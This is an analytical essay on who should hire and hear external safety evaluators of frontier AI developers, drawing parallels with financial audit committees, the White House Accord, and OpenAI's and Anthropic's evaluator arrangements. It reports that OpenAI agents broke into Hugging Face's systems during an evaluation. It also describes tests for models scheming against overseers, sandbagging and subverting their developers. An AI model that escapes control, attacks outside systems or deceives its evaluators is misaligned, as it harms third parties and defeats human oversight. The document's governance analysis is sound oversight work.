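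But an insurer's interests are not the same as the shareholders'. It pays out when accounts make a company look too healthy, so it might favour an auditor who makes every company look worse than it is. Its losses stop at the policy limit, while a collapse on the scale of Enron can cost investors far more. After a scandal it would have a reason to deny that the accounts were wrong, and the auditor, a key witness, would be working for it. Managers could also shop for a lenient insurer instead of a lenient auditor, although a published premium would make that easier to notice. The scheme apparently remains a proposal, so the evidence on who hires auditors can't show how serious these problems would be.

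### What the company and its investors would give up

Any scheme that often brings in a new auditor loses knowledge of the company. A new audit team spends its first year learning where the risks are, and it is easiest to mislead during that year. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite an estimate that forcing companies to change audit firms raises audit costs by 15% to 25%. They think changing the lead partner is a cheaper way to break up a cosy relationship with management. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need assignments longer than the one year they used. Longer assignments would preserve knowledge but give the auditor more time to grow close to management.

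Assignment by an outsider also weakens competition on quality. In a random draw, the best auditor gets no more work than the worst. Korea's system before 1984 had a reputation for weak competition of this kind. Gujarat's bonuses substituted for competition by paying auditors for accuracy, which worked because the researchers could measure it. A fair formula would be much harder to find for financial audits, because a clean opinion can reflect either honest accounts or a lazy auditor.

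Competition for clients does not necessarily reward quality either. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite a 2019 study by Cowle and Rowe in which audit offices that reported even one serious weakness in a client's internal controls later lost revenue and attracted fewer clients. Audit committees were formally responsible for hiring auditors throughout. If committees punish strict auditors, little may be lost by having an outsider choose the auditor and ending that competition.

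Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez would still keep the audit committee but change who sits on it. Most members would have financial expertise, and all would have enough time for the work. At companies with a controlling shareholder, minority investors would appoint at least one independent director. This would leave the choice of auditor with people who can learn about the business and whom shareholders can hold to account.

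Responsibility is less clear when an outsider chooses the auditor. If a designated auditor misses a fraud, the audit committee can say that it would have picked someone else, and the regulator can say that supervising the work was the committee's job. The regulator may also be slower to investigate an auditor it appointed, because a finding against the auditor would reflect badly on its choice.

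## Who hires and hears the external evaluators of AI developers today?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, still choose their own outside examiners, unlike the Gujarat plants, whose regulator took that choice away. No US federal law puts a board committee in charge of hiring and overseeing these examiners, as Section 301 does for the auditors of listed companies. But since September 2026, the leading developers have promised to use outside examiners and to let a board committee hear their findings.

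The evaluators are mostly small nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). They attracted little attention until the summer, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CNBC, the promises did not settle how to fund the evaluators, how much access to give them or whom they should report to.

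### What an evaluator does

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. In one, outside groups run their own tests on a model before its release. For GPT-5, they tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, scheme against its overseers, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. Testers in biology and cybersecurity also used versions without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it. Several groups read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

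Other groups review the developer's methods instead of running tests themselves. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and alter, and wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous. Few outsiders have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI ran it and the reviewers spent several weeks examining the method and results. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

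Developers also ask specialists to try a model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5, a panel of experts worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

Embedded evaluation is a newer arrangement in which evaluators work inside the company for months, with some of the access that its own staff have. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to bring in evaluators on these terms. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

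Evaluators have no equivalent of accounting principles to check a model against. A result also depends on the software and tools around the model, so a low score may only mean that the tester gave the model poor tools. For this reason OpenAI wants evaluation reports to specify which claim a test was designed to examine. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI has an interest in how these reports are written because its models are among those evaluated.

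### What OpenAI's contracts allowed in 2025

OpenAI's 2025 account includes excerpts from its contracts, which call the evaluator the "Supplier". OpenAI invited the evaluators and offered to pay all of them, directly or by covering the cost of using its models. It said no payment depended on the result. Some evaluators turned the money down.

The evaluator signed a confidentiality agreement and could publish only after OpenAI approved the text in writing. Under one excerpt, confidential information included everything an unreleased model produced, any work the evaluator created with that model, and the terms of the contract. An evaluator who thought the terms too restrictive therefore couldn't publish them without OpenAI's approval, though OpenAI has now published some of them. Under another excerpt, most information stopped being confidential after two years.

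OpenAI said it reviewed evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It listed reports it had reviewed, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on an earlier model, o1. These reports show that OpenAI let evaluators publish at length, but not how often it refused or asked for changes, because a blocked report would itself be confidential.

Financial auditors also keep their clients' secrets, but clients cannot approve or block the audit opinion. The contract excerpts contain nothing like the public filing that follows an auditor's departure.

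### The Hugging Face reviews

The reviews of the Hugging Face incident were an early test of how outsiders would examine a serious failure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation of their hacking ability. On August 26, OpenAI published a report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own, according to Fortune. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

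METR called its work a "brief independent investigation". OpenAI counts an investigation after the incident among its years of work with outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This suggests that OpenAI requested the reviews, or at least agreed to them, and gave the evaluators the material they worked from. An outsider could have studied the damage at Hugging Face without OpenAI's help, but not the agents' reasoning or their messages to each other, unless Hugging Face had copies.

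OpenAI probably also saw the reviews before the public did. Three organisations published them on the same day, which is rarely a coincidence, and OpenAI's contracts of the year before would have entitled it to read and approve the text. If it did read the drafts, it may only have checked them for secrets and factual errors, but readers could not compare the drafts with the published versions.

At WorldCom and Super Micro, by contrast, directors rather than management commissioned the investigations. ITPro's account of the Hugging Face investigation mentions only the company, so OpenAI's directors could have helped commission it.

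The Hugging Face incident has since brought in examiners whom OpenAI did not choose. ITPro reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A state that sues can demand documents through the courts, which no evaluator working by invitation can do.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord.

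Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep the models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside
- an independent committee of the board that will "oversee and receive reports from" the staff who run the controls and the internal and external auditors, and make sure that somebody fixes the problems they find

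A listed company's finance staff, internal auditors, external auditor and audit committee are related in much the same way. The main difference is that the accord gives the board committee only oversight, while Section 301 also gives the audit committee the power to hire and pay the auditor.

The accord does not specify who appoints the evaluator. In the wording CNBC quotes, a company will "partner with" one. A chief executive could choose the evaluator, set the fee and end the contract without breaking the company's promise, as long as the committee received the reports. The company could also give those decisions to the committee.

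The accord also calls the evaluator, its assessments and the committee "independent", but none of the four commitments defines the word. They would not keep a director who fails the SEC's fee test off a committee that oversees AI safety. They also don't mention publication, so a company could keep every report between the evaluator and the company's own staff and directors.

The signatories also did not accept any outside supervision. The accord names no auditors, sets no standards for what they should test, assigns no agency to check compliance and includes no penalties, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government either. The companies will instead meet regularly to write standards themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks this may raise antitrust concerns,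 because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei signed the accord but stressed that it was only "a start".

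### The deadlines

The companies agreed on dates for some of these steps at a meeting with administration officials on December 3, 2026. They will form the internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes. By the same day they will announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

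"Hire" is firmer than "partner with", but the statement, as CNA quotes it, still doesn't say who at the company does the hiring. The order of the dates also matters, because a company that has no such committee yet could engage its auditor in December and first convene the committee in late January. The directors would then oversee an auditor someone else had chosen. The auditor might also start checking the company's controls before the company had settled the standards for them.

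The deadlines allow a company to make the choice before or after its directors meet. A company that wanted its directors to choose could still have them meet before the new year, and OpenAI already has a board safety committee.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators before the accord, and their arrangements are the most detailed so far. In difficult negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. Some of the information they wanted to protect was also relevant to judging a model's risk.

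Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. It is developing three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

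METR is in the top tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

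The right to question a redaction in public is a protection that the 2025 OpenAI contracts did not provide. If Anthropic removed a paragraph merely because it was embarrassing, METR could at least tell readers that it disagreed with the removal. Readers would still not know what the paragraph contained, so the protection depends on how much METR's complaint would hurt Anthropic.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and it has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic writes these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and METR has reviewed several of them over the past year. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

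Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is also working with Anthropic on evaluations. Anthropic is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Hugging Face would bring first-hand experience of what an escaped agent can do, but some might not see it as neutral because it was the victim of agents from one of Anthropic's rivals.

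Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which it defines as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. This is a reasonable test, but Anthropic wrote it and will apply it. A small nonprofit with one large source of income could have trouble passing. METR's staff also need Anthropic's computers and offices to do the work, which is hard to separate completely from operational dependence.

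### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, a week before the accord, OpenAI published the principles it wants outside assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI named four areas to test and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers often give companies the same grace period because a published flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it, but it also means that the company learns of problems before the public does.

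On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its protocols include rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the accord, so it may intend these four to meet the requirement for an external evaluator.

The assessors have different jobs. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether its models behave as intended.

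Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining showed some independence, but the possibility of another offer would give Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

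Apollo's terms are the clearest on how an embedded evaluator's findings reach the public. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports with their methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

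A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it can publish. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI may refuse, but Apollo can then report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

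The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from staff who misremember. But the most useful thing an employee can tell an outsider may not be in the records, and in that case the company decides whether readers learn its substance.

### Complaints about OpenAI's terms

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. HeadTopics (2026), which carried the NPR story, reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

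OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The replies make some fair points, and OpenAI does give the four groups more access than outside testers had in 2025. But the replies don't show that this access matches an employee's, which Altman had promised. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms don't meet that pledge. He thought it plausible that the terms satisfy the accord, whose standard is much lower.

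Staff had another reason to be careful about talking to evaluators. In the autumn OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

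Outsiders can't tell who is right, since a company may legitimately dismiss people for leaking secrets but may also describe raising a concern as leaking. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed an arrangement for evaluators that resembles the confidential complaints channel to an audit committee. It called on developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's published terms at OpenAI do not provide for private interviews with employees outside the approved list.

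### Who hears inside the company

Evaluators' reports go to an independent board committee under the accord. OpenAI already had a candidate for this role, its board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions.

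Under this arrangement, management therefore makes the decision about a model, and the committee can question it afterward. The committee might hear about an external evaluation from the evaluator, or only through the executives whose decisions it reviews. Enron's directors depended on executives for much of what they knew about the LJM partnerships.

When OpenAI restructured, its nonprofit parent kept full control over a narrow set of safety decisions, under commitments that state attorneys general had obtained, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group thinks these decisions include how quickly to resume training a model after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and it sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight it should. The group campaigns on how OpenAI handled the restructuring, so it is not a neutral source. But if it is right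 that the nonprofit is responsible for the decision to resume training, the nonprofit's directors need the evaluators' findings before they decide.

### State laws and the European code

Lawmakers have started to write external evaluation into law. Illinois requires safety audits, and new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Validation could work somewhat like Gujarat's certificates for pollution auditors. It would control who is qualified to do the work, but developers might still choose among those who qualify. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would combine independent third-party evaluation with duties on risk management and corporate governance.

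In the European Union, a regulator is among those who receive evaluators' findings. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most advanced models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

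The developer still finds and appoints the evaluator. But it must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, with any available evaluator reports that confidentiality allows it to share. If no external evaluator took part, it must explain why. The office can therefore notice a missing evaluation, which the public usually can't.

Governments also test models. OpenAI works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, Crowell & Moring reports. A government tester can work without the developer's funding, but under a voluntary scheme it still needs the developer's permission.

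### Payment and the power to stop

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the main problem was that evaluators need money from somewhere. METR, which is funded mostly by donations, has in the past refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. If it has kept that policy, Anthropic and OpenAI can't threaten to withhold fees, but they can still threaten to withhold the access it needs to do this kind of work.

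Unlike an audit firm, METR has no future profit from a client to lose, but it could lose access to the leading companies, which its influence depends on. Anthropic and OpenAI have both now given it access, so if it fell out with one, it could still evaluate the other.

A developer that issues the evaluators' laptops and passes can probably end an embedded evaluation when it wants to, whatever the contract says. It would then face questions from the press and, under the accord, from its own committee, but no rule like the one on auditor changes would require it to give reasons.

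The table lists the main arrangements as of early December 2026. "Presumably" marks an inference from who controls the access or the money.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company; the text names nobody within it | Not specified | Not specified | Independent board committee | No publication required |
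| OpenAI's outside testing, 2025 terms | OpenAI | OpenAI offers payment; some decline | Presumably OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's summaries; the evaluator's own report if OpenAI approves |
| Hugging Face reviews | Presumably OpenAI | Unclear | Finished in August 2026 | Presumably OpenAI first | Reports by METR and Redwood |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic | Unclear | Presumably Anthropic | Anthropic | A review, if Anthropic approves |
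| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Presumably METR's donors | Presumably Anthropic | Anthropic, which may ask for redactions, then the public | METR's findings, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI | Planned to last four months; presumably OpenAI could stop it sooner | OpenAI, which may ask for redactions, then the public | Two reports |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Selected findings |
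| EU code of practice | The developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | The developer and the EU's AI Office | A summary of the developer's report, where needed |

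## Who inside an AI developer should commission external evaluations?

The White House Accord lets each company decide who hires its external auditor. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq accepts that an evaluator whom the company picks and pays can still do a useful review if something protects the evaluator's independence. One possible protection is to give control of the contract to people who would not suffer from a bad result.

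A developer could make the team that builds or tests the model responsible for hiring external evaluators, or it could assign that job to internal auditors who report to the board or to an independent committee of the board. It could also assign the job to a body separate from the ordinary board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

### The team that works on the model

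A safety team knows which tests are worth running and can give an evaluator a working copy of the model the same afternoon. Speed matters because the model keeps changing. METR's study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run uses checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and monitoring records, and METR will revise its searches as the work proceeds. A committee that meets eight times a year could not run that kind of study.

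Much outside testing is also closer to a service than to an audit. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and a team that had to ask a director first would probably seek this sort of help less often.

A safety team is a poor choice to commission an external evaluation of its own work. METR is looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, so whoever runs those tests and monitors is like a CFO choosing the company's auditor. Unlike a finance department, a safety team has one reason to want a bad finding, which can help it argue for more time. But its head usually answers to the same chief executive as the product team, and she would have to explain why outsiders found something she did not. A product team with a launch date has even less reason to want bad news.

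### Internal auditors

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a group of full-time staff, independent of senior management, to check whether the company's risk management works. They would report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett takes the idea from the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. In that model, the people who make the product are mainly responsible for its risks, specialists such as a safety team help and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both.

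Schuett also stresses that companies need to coordinate internal and external examiners. Internal auditors seem well placed to hire external examiners because they are at the company every day, know who keeps the logs and are not responsible for launching products. They could also give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and staff could bring concerns to them.

Some studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because careful companies are more likely to invest in it. WorldCom's internal auditors exposed a fraud run by the CFO they mostly reported to, but a company shouldn't count on its internal auditors being that brave.

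Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its quality depends on the individuals who do it. If the chief executive sets the head auditor's salary and she hopes for a promotion, she has reason to choose evaluators he will find acceptable, even if he never asks her to. The board committee would therefore also have to control her appointment and pay.

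*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines practical questions that are still open: what internal auditors should cover beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information they need, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should audit. An employee can see secrets that a company would hesitate to show an outside firm, but she depends on the company for her income. The paper leaves to future research how internal auditors, external evaluators, safety teams and boards should divide the work.

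### A board committee that can hire and fire

An independent board committee has the authority to stop a chief executive from dropping an evaluator. With powers like those in Section 301, it would choose the evaluator, approve the terms, hear the findings without management present, and be the only body able to end the work.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has some of the authority it would need to commission external evaluations. Under OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee and the full board can delay a model's release until safety concerns are addressed. But the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, so an evaluator hired by the committee would give it a second source of information.

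According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Two busy people are a weak check on a company of Anthropic's size, although Rule 10A-3 doesn't set a minimum size for audit committees either.

Audit committees have often left the choice of auditor largely to management. A board's safety committee would probably do the same, since the safety team knows the few qualified evaluators and the directors mostly don't. But independent audit committees in the 1990s seemed to protect auditors who gave bad news from being dismissed. A safety committee that approves whichever evaluator the team suggests may therefore still protect that evaluator if the team later wants to dismiss it.

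### Anthropic's trust

Directors of an ordinary company have a duty to the company and its shareholders. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public.

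The trust exists to keep the directors to that balance. Its five trustees are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds a special class of stock that earns no money but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through those directors. The trust can reportedly also request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. If so, it already has part of the power that Section 301 gave to audit committees.

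Trustees own no shares that would lose value if a launch were delayed, so they have less financial reason to oppose a delay than almost anyone else connected with the company.

The trust's hold on the board may be weaker than "majority" implies. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but that director can't join or leave the board without the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. This detail needs some caution because HeadTopics rewrites other outlets' stories and gets the founders' share of the vote slightly wrong. But it is consistent with KSL's report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on the nominating committee.

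If the seventh seat were empty and the other six directors split evenly, the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. Before the filing, the chief executive broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The agreement that governs the trust was not public then. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

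### OpenAI's nonprofit

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has stronger powers on paper. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, according to Not For Private Gain. It also oversees the company's safety and security decisions through the Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk. In those decisions, OpenAI must consider only its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance their mission against profit.

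At OpenAI, then, the board committee and the separate body are largely the same, and it is doubtful how separate either is from the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by critics of the company, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. Christiano's appointment met a condition California's attorney general had set when OpenAI restructured. The other nine must oversee decisions they may have helped make as directors of the company.

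The critics call this overlap a structural conflict of interest, which seems fair. But a director who sits on both boards learns about the business as it happens. A nonprofit board with no ties to the company might be as easy to keep uninformed as Enron's audit committee was.

### Rule 10A-3 rewritten for evaluators

Rule 10A-3 sets five standards for audit committees, and most of them carry over to AI evaluation with some changes.

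The committee would be directly responsible for appointing the evaluator, deciding whether to keep it and settling its disputes with management. These might concern the scope of a test, a redaction or OpenAI's refusal to confirm what an employee said. An audit committee's control over its auditor's pay carries over less well, because an evaluator such as METR depends on access rather than fees. The committee would instead have to control access, so that nobody else could withdraw an evaluator's passes, computers or copies of the model.

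The fee test for independence would transfer almost unchanged to AI developers, and would bar a director whose law firm worked for the developer from the committee. But Rule 10A-3 lets committee members own shares, on the reasonable theory that shareholders want honest accounts. It is less clear that shareholders want an honest safety test that delays a product. Anthropic's expected valuation is $1.5 trillion. A director with a thousandth of one percent of the company would hold $15 million in shares, and a delay that cut the company's value by 5% would cost her $750,000. Anthropic expects its evaluators to hold no equity, and a rule for AI should probably require the same of the directors who hire them, or at least require that they be paid in cash.

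**Complaints.** AI developers could easily adopt a confidential channel to the committee, and it may be the most urgent of the five. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed this autumn had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. If established procedures let staff take concerns to the committee, and let the committee pass them to the evaluator, employees could raise concerns without breaking the rules. Evaluators' staff should be able to use the channel too. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in accounting, because perhaps only four or five people know about a problem in a particular training run.

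An audit committee can hire its own lawyers and accountants, and a safety committee would need its own technical advisers even more. They would be hard to find, because many of the people who can judge a dangerous-capability test work for a developer or for one of the evaluators. A rule that gave the committee a budget for advisers would do little unless it also gave the advisers access to the model.

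The company would pay the evaluator whatever the committee thought appropriate, as it does now for audits. Companies this rich can probably afford the fee easily, but evaluators also need computing capacity, engineers' time and enough days before a launch to finish. Taking two engineers off a project for the last week before a release may cost the company more than the evaluator's whole fee. The committee should be able to demand all three resources.

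An exchange can also delist a company that does not comply with Rule 10A-3. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. It will be a "controlled company", which exempts it from some governance rules but not from this one. An independent committee will therefore have to hire the firm that audits Anthropic's revenue, but no comparable rule covers the people who test its models. A similar exchange rule for evaluators would not apply to developers that stayed private.

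### A bad finding two weeks before launch

Suppose a company's own test finds that a new model can complete 6 of 20 steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure. An outside evaluator, using better tools, gets it to complete 13. Under the company's rules, a score of 10 or more requires extra safeguards, which would take six weeks to build, but the launch is in two weeks. The team says the evaluator's graders were too generous on three of the answers, and it wants to let the evaluator's contract lapse and hire a group it considers more rigorous.

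The complaint may be partly right, as complaints about auditors often are. What happens next depends on who holds the contract.

If the product team holds the contract, it lapses, and perhaps nobody senior hears why. An evaluator who expected this might have graded more strictly from the start. If the safety team holds the contract, the evaluator has a better chance, but the head of safety must choose between defending her own team's figure of 6 and the outside evaluator's 13, and her boss wants to launch.

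An internal auditor could read the transcripts of both tests within a few days. She might agree about the three answers and notice that the score is still 10, which is enough to require the safeguards. She would then refuse to end the contract and tell the board. This depends on her understanding the biology or finding someone who does. Otherwise, she may only confirm that the team followed its procedure for changing suppliers.

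If a board committee holds the contract, the evaluator can call its chair. The committee hears both sides and, with a technical adviser, reaches the same score of 10. It keeps the evaluator and, if it has authority like that of OpenAI's committee, can delay the launch. Without an adviser, its members have ten days to weigh a long rebuttal from the team that built the model against a short report from a nonprofit. They might well keep the evaluator for now and let that team choose the next one.

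Anthropic's trustees would lose the least from a delay, but they might be the last to hear about the dispute. Their main formal power, replacing directors, is too drastic for a disagreement over three answers. They would be more useful if the company needed their approval to drop an evaluator. OpenAI's nonprofit could act faster because its committee can order the company to reduce the risk, provided that directors who sit on both boards were willing to give the order.

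The committee seems best placed to hold the contract, with an internal auditor doing the daily work. Teams should be free to hire outsiders to help with their own research, since requiring a director's approval would mainly discourage it. The trust or nonprofit could choose the committee's members and hear from any evaluator the committee wanted to drop. If a company adopts only one rule, it should be that only the committee may end or decline to renew an evaluation within, say, a year of an unfavourable finding. This rule would apply exactly when an evaluator needs protection, and it would not require directors to be good at choosing evaluators.

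### What would make a director an AI expert?

The outcome in the example is better if someone on the committee can understand the test. A disclosure rule like Section 407 could require companies to say whether any member has the expertise to do so, but regulators would first have to define that expertise.

The SEC's definition of an audit committee financial expert starts with an understanding of accounting principles. AI evaluation has no equivalent principles, so a definition of an expert in it would have to start with skills. The most important is probably knowing how a test can mislead, for example because the model had poor tools or deliberately did badly. An expert should also have designed, run or closely reviewed tests of dangerous capabilities, and should understand the controls around a model, such as the systems that monitor it.

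According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will assess four claims in its work at OpenAI: that training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. A director would have to judge claims like these. If told that the second one held up, for example, the director should ask how hard the testers tried to elicit subversion.

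The SEC required an audit committee financial expert to have all five of the attributes it listed. A similar requirement for AI experts would be a mistake, because few people understand biological weapons, computer intrusion and model training equally well. A better rule would have companies disclose which of these fields each expert knows and how they learned it. The rule would also need to limit how old the experience can be, since experience testing models from five years ago may not help much with today's, while accounting experience stays useful far longer.

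Regulators would also have to decide whether supervisory experience counts, as the SEC did. Narasimhan runs a company that has to prove its drugs are safe, which is good training in reading evidence sceptically, but he presumably hasn't tested a model. Liddell was once Microsoft's CFO and would probably count as a financial expert. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs joined Anthropic's trust in October. He must know a great deal about faulty measurements, though not necessarily of AI. All three would qualify under a broad definition, and possibly none under a narrow one.

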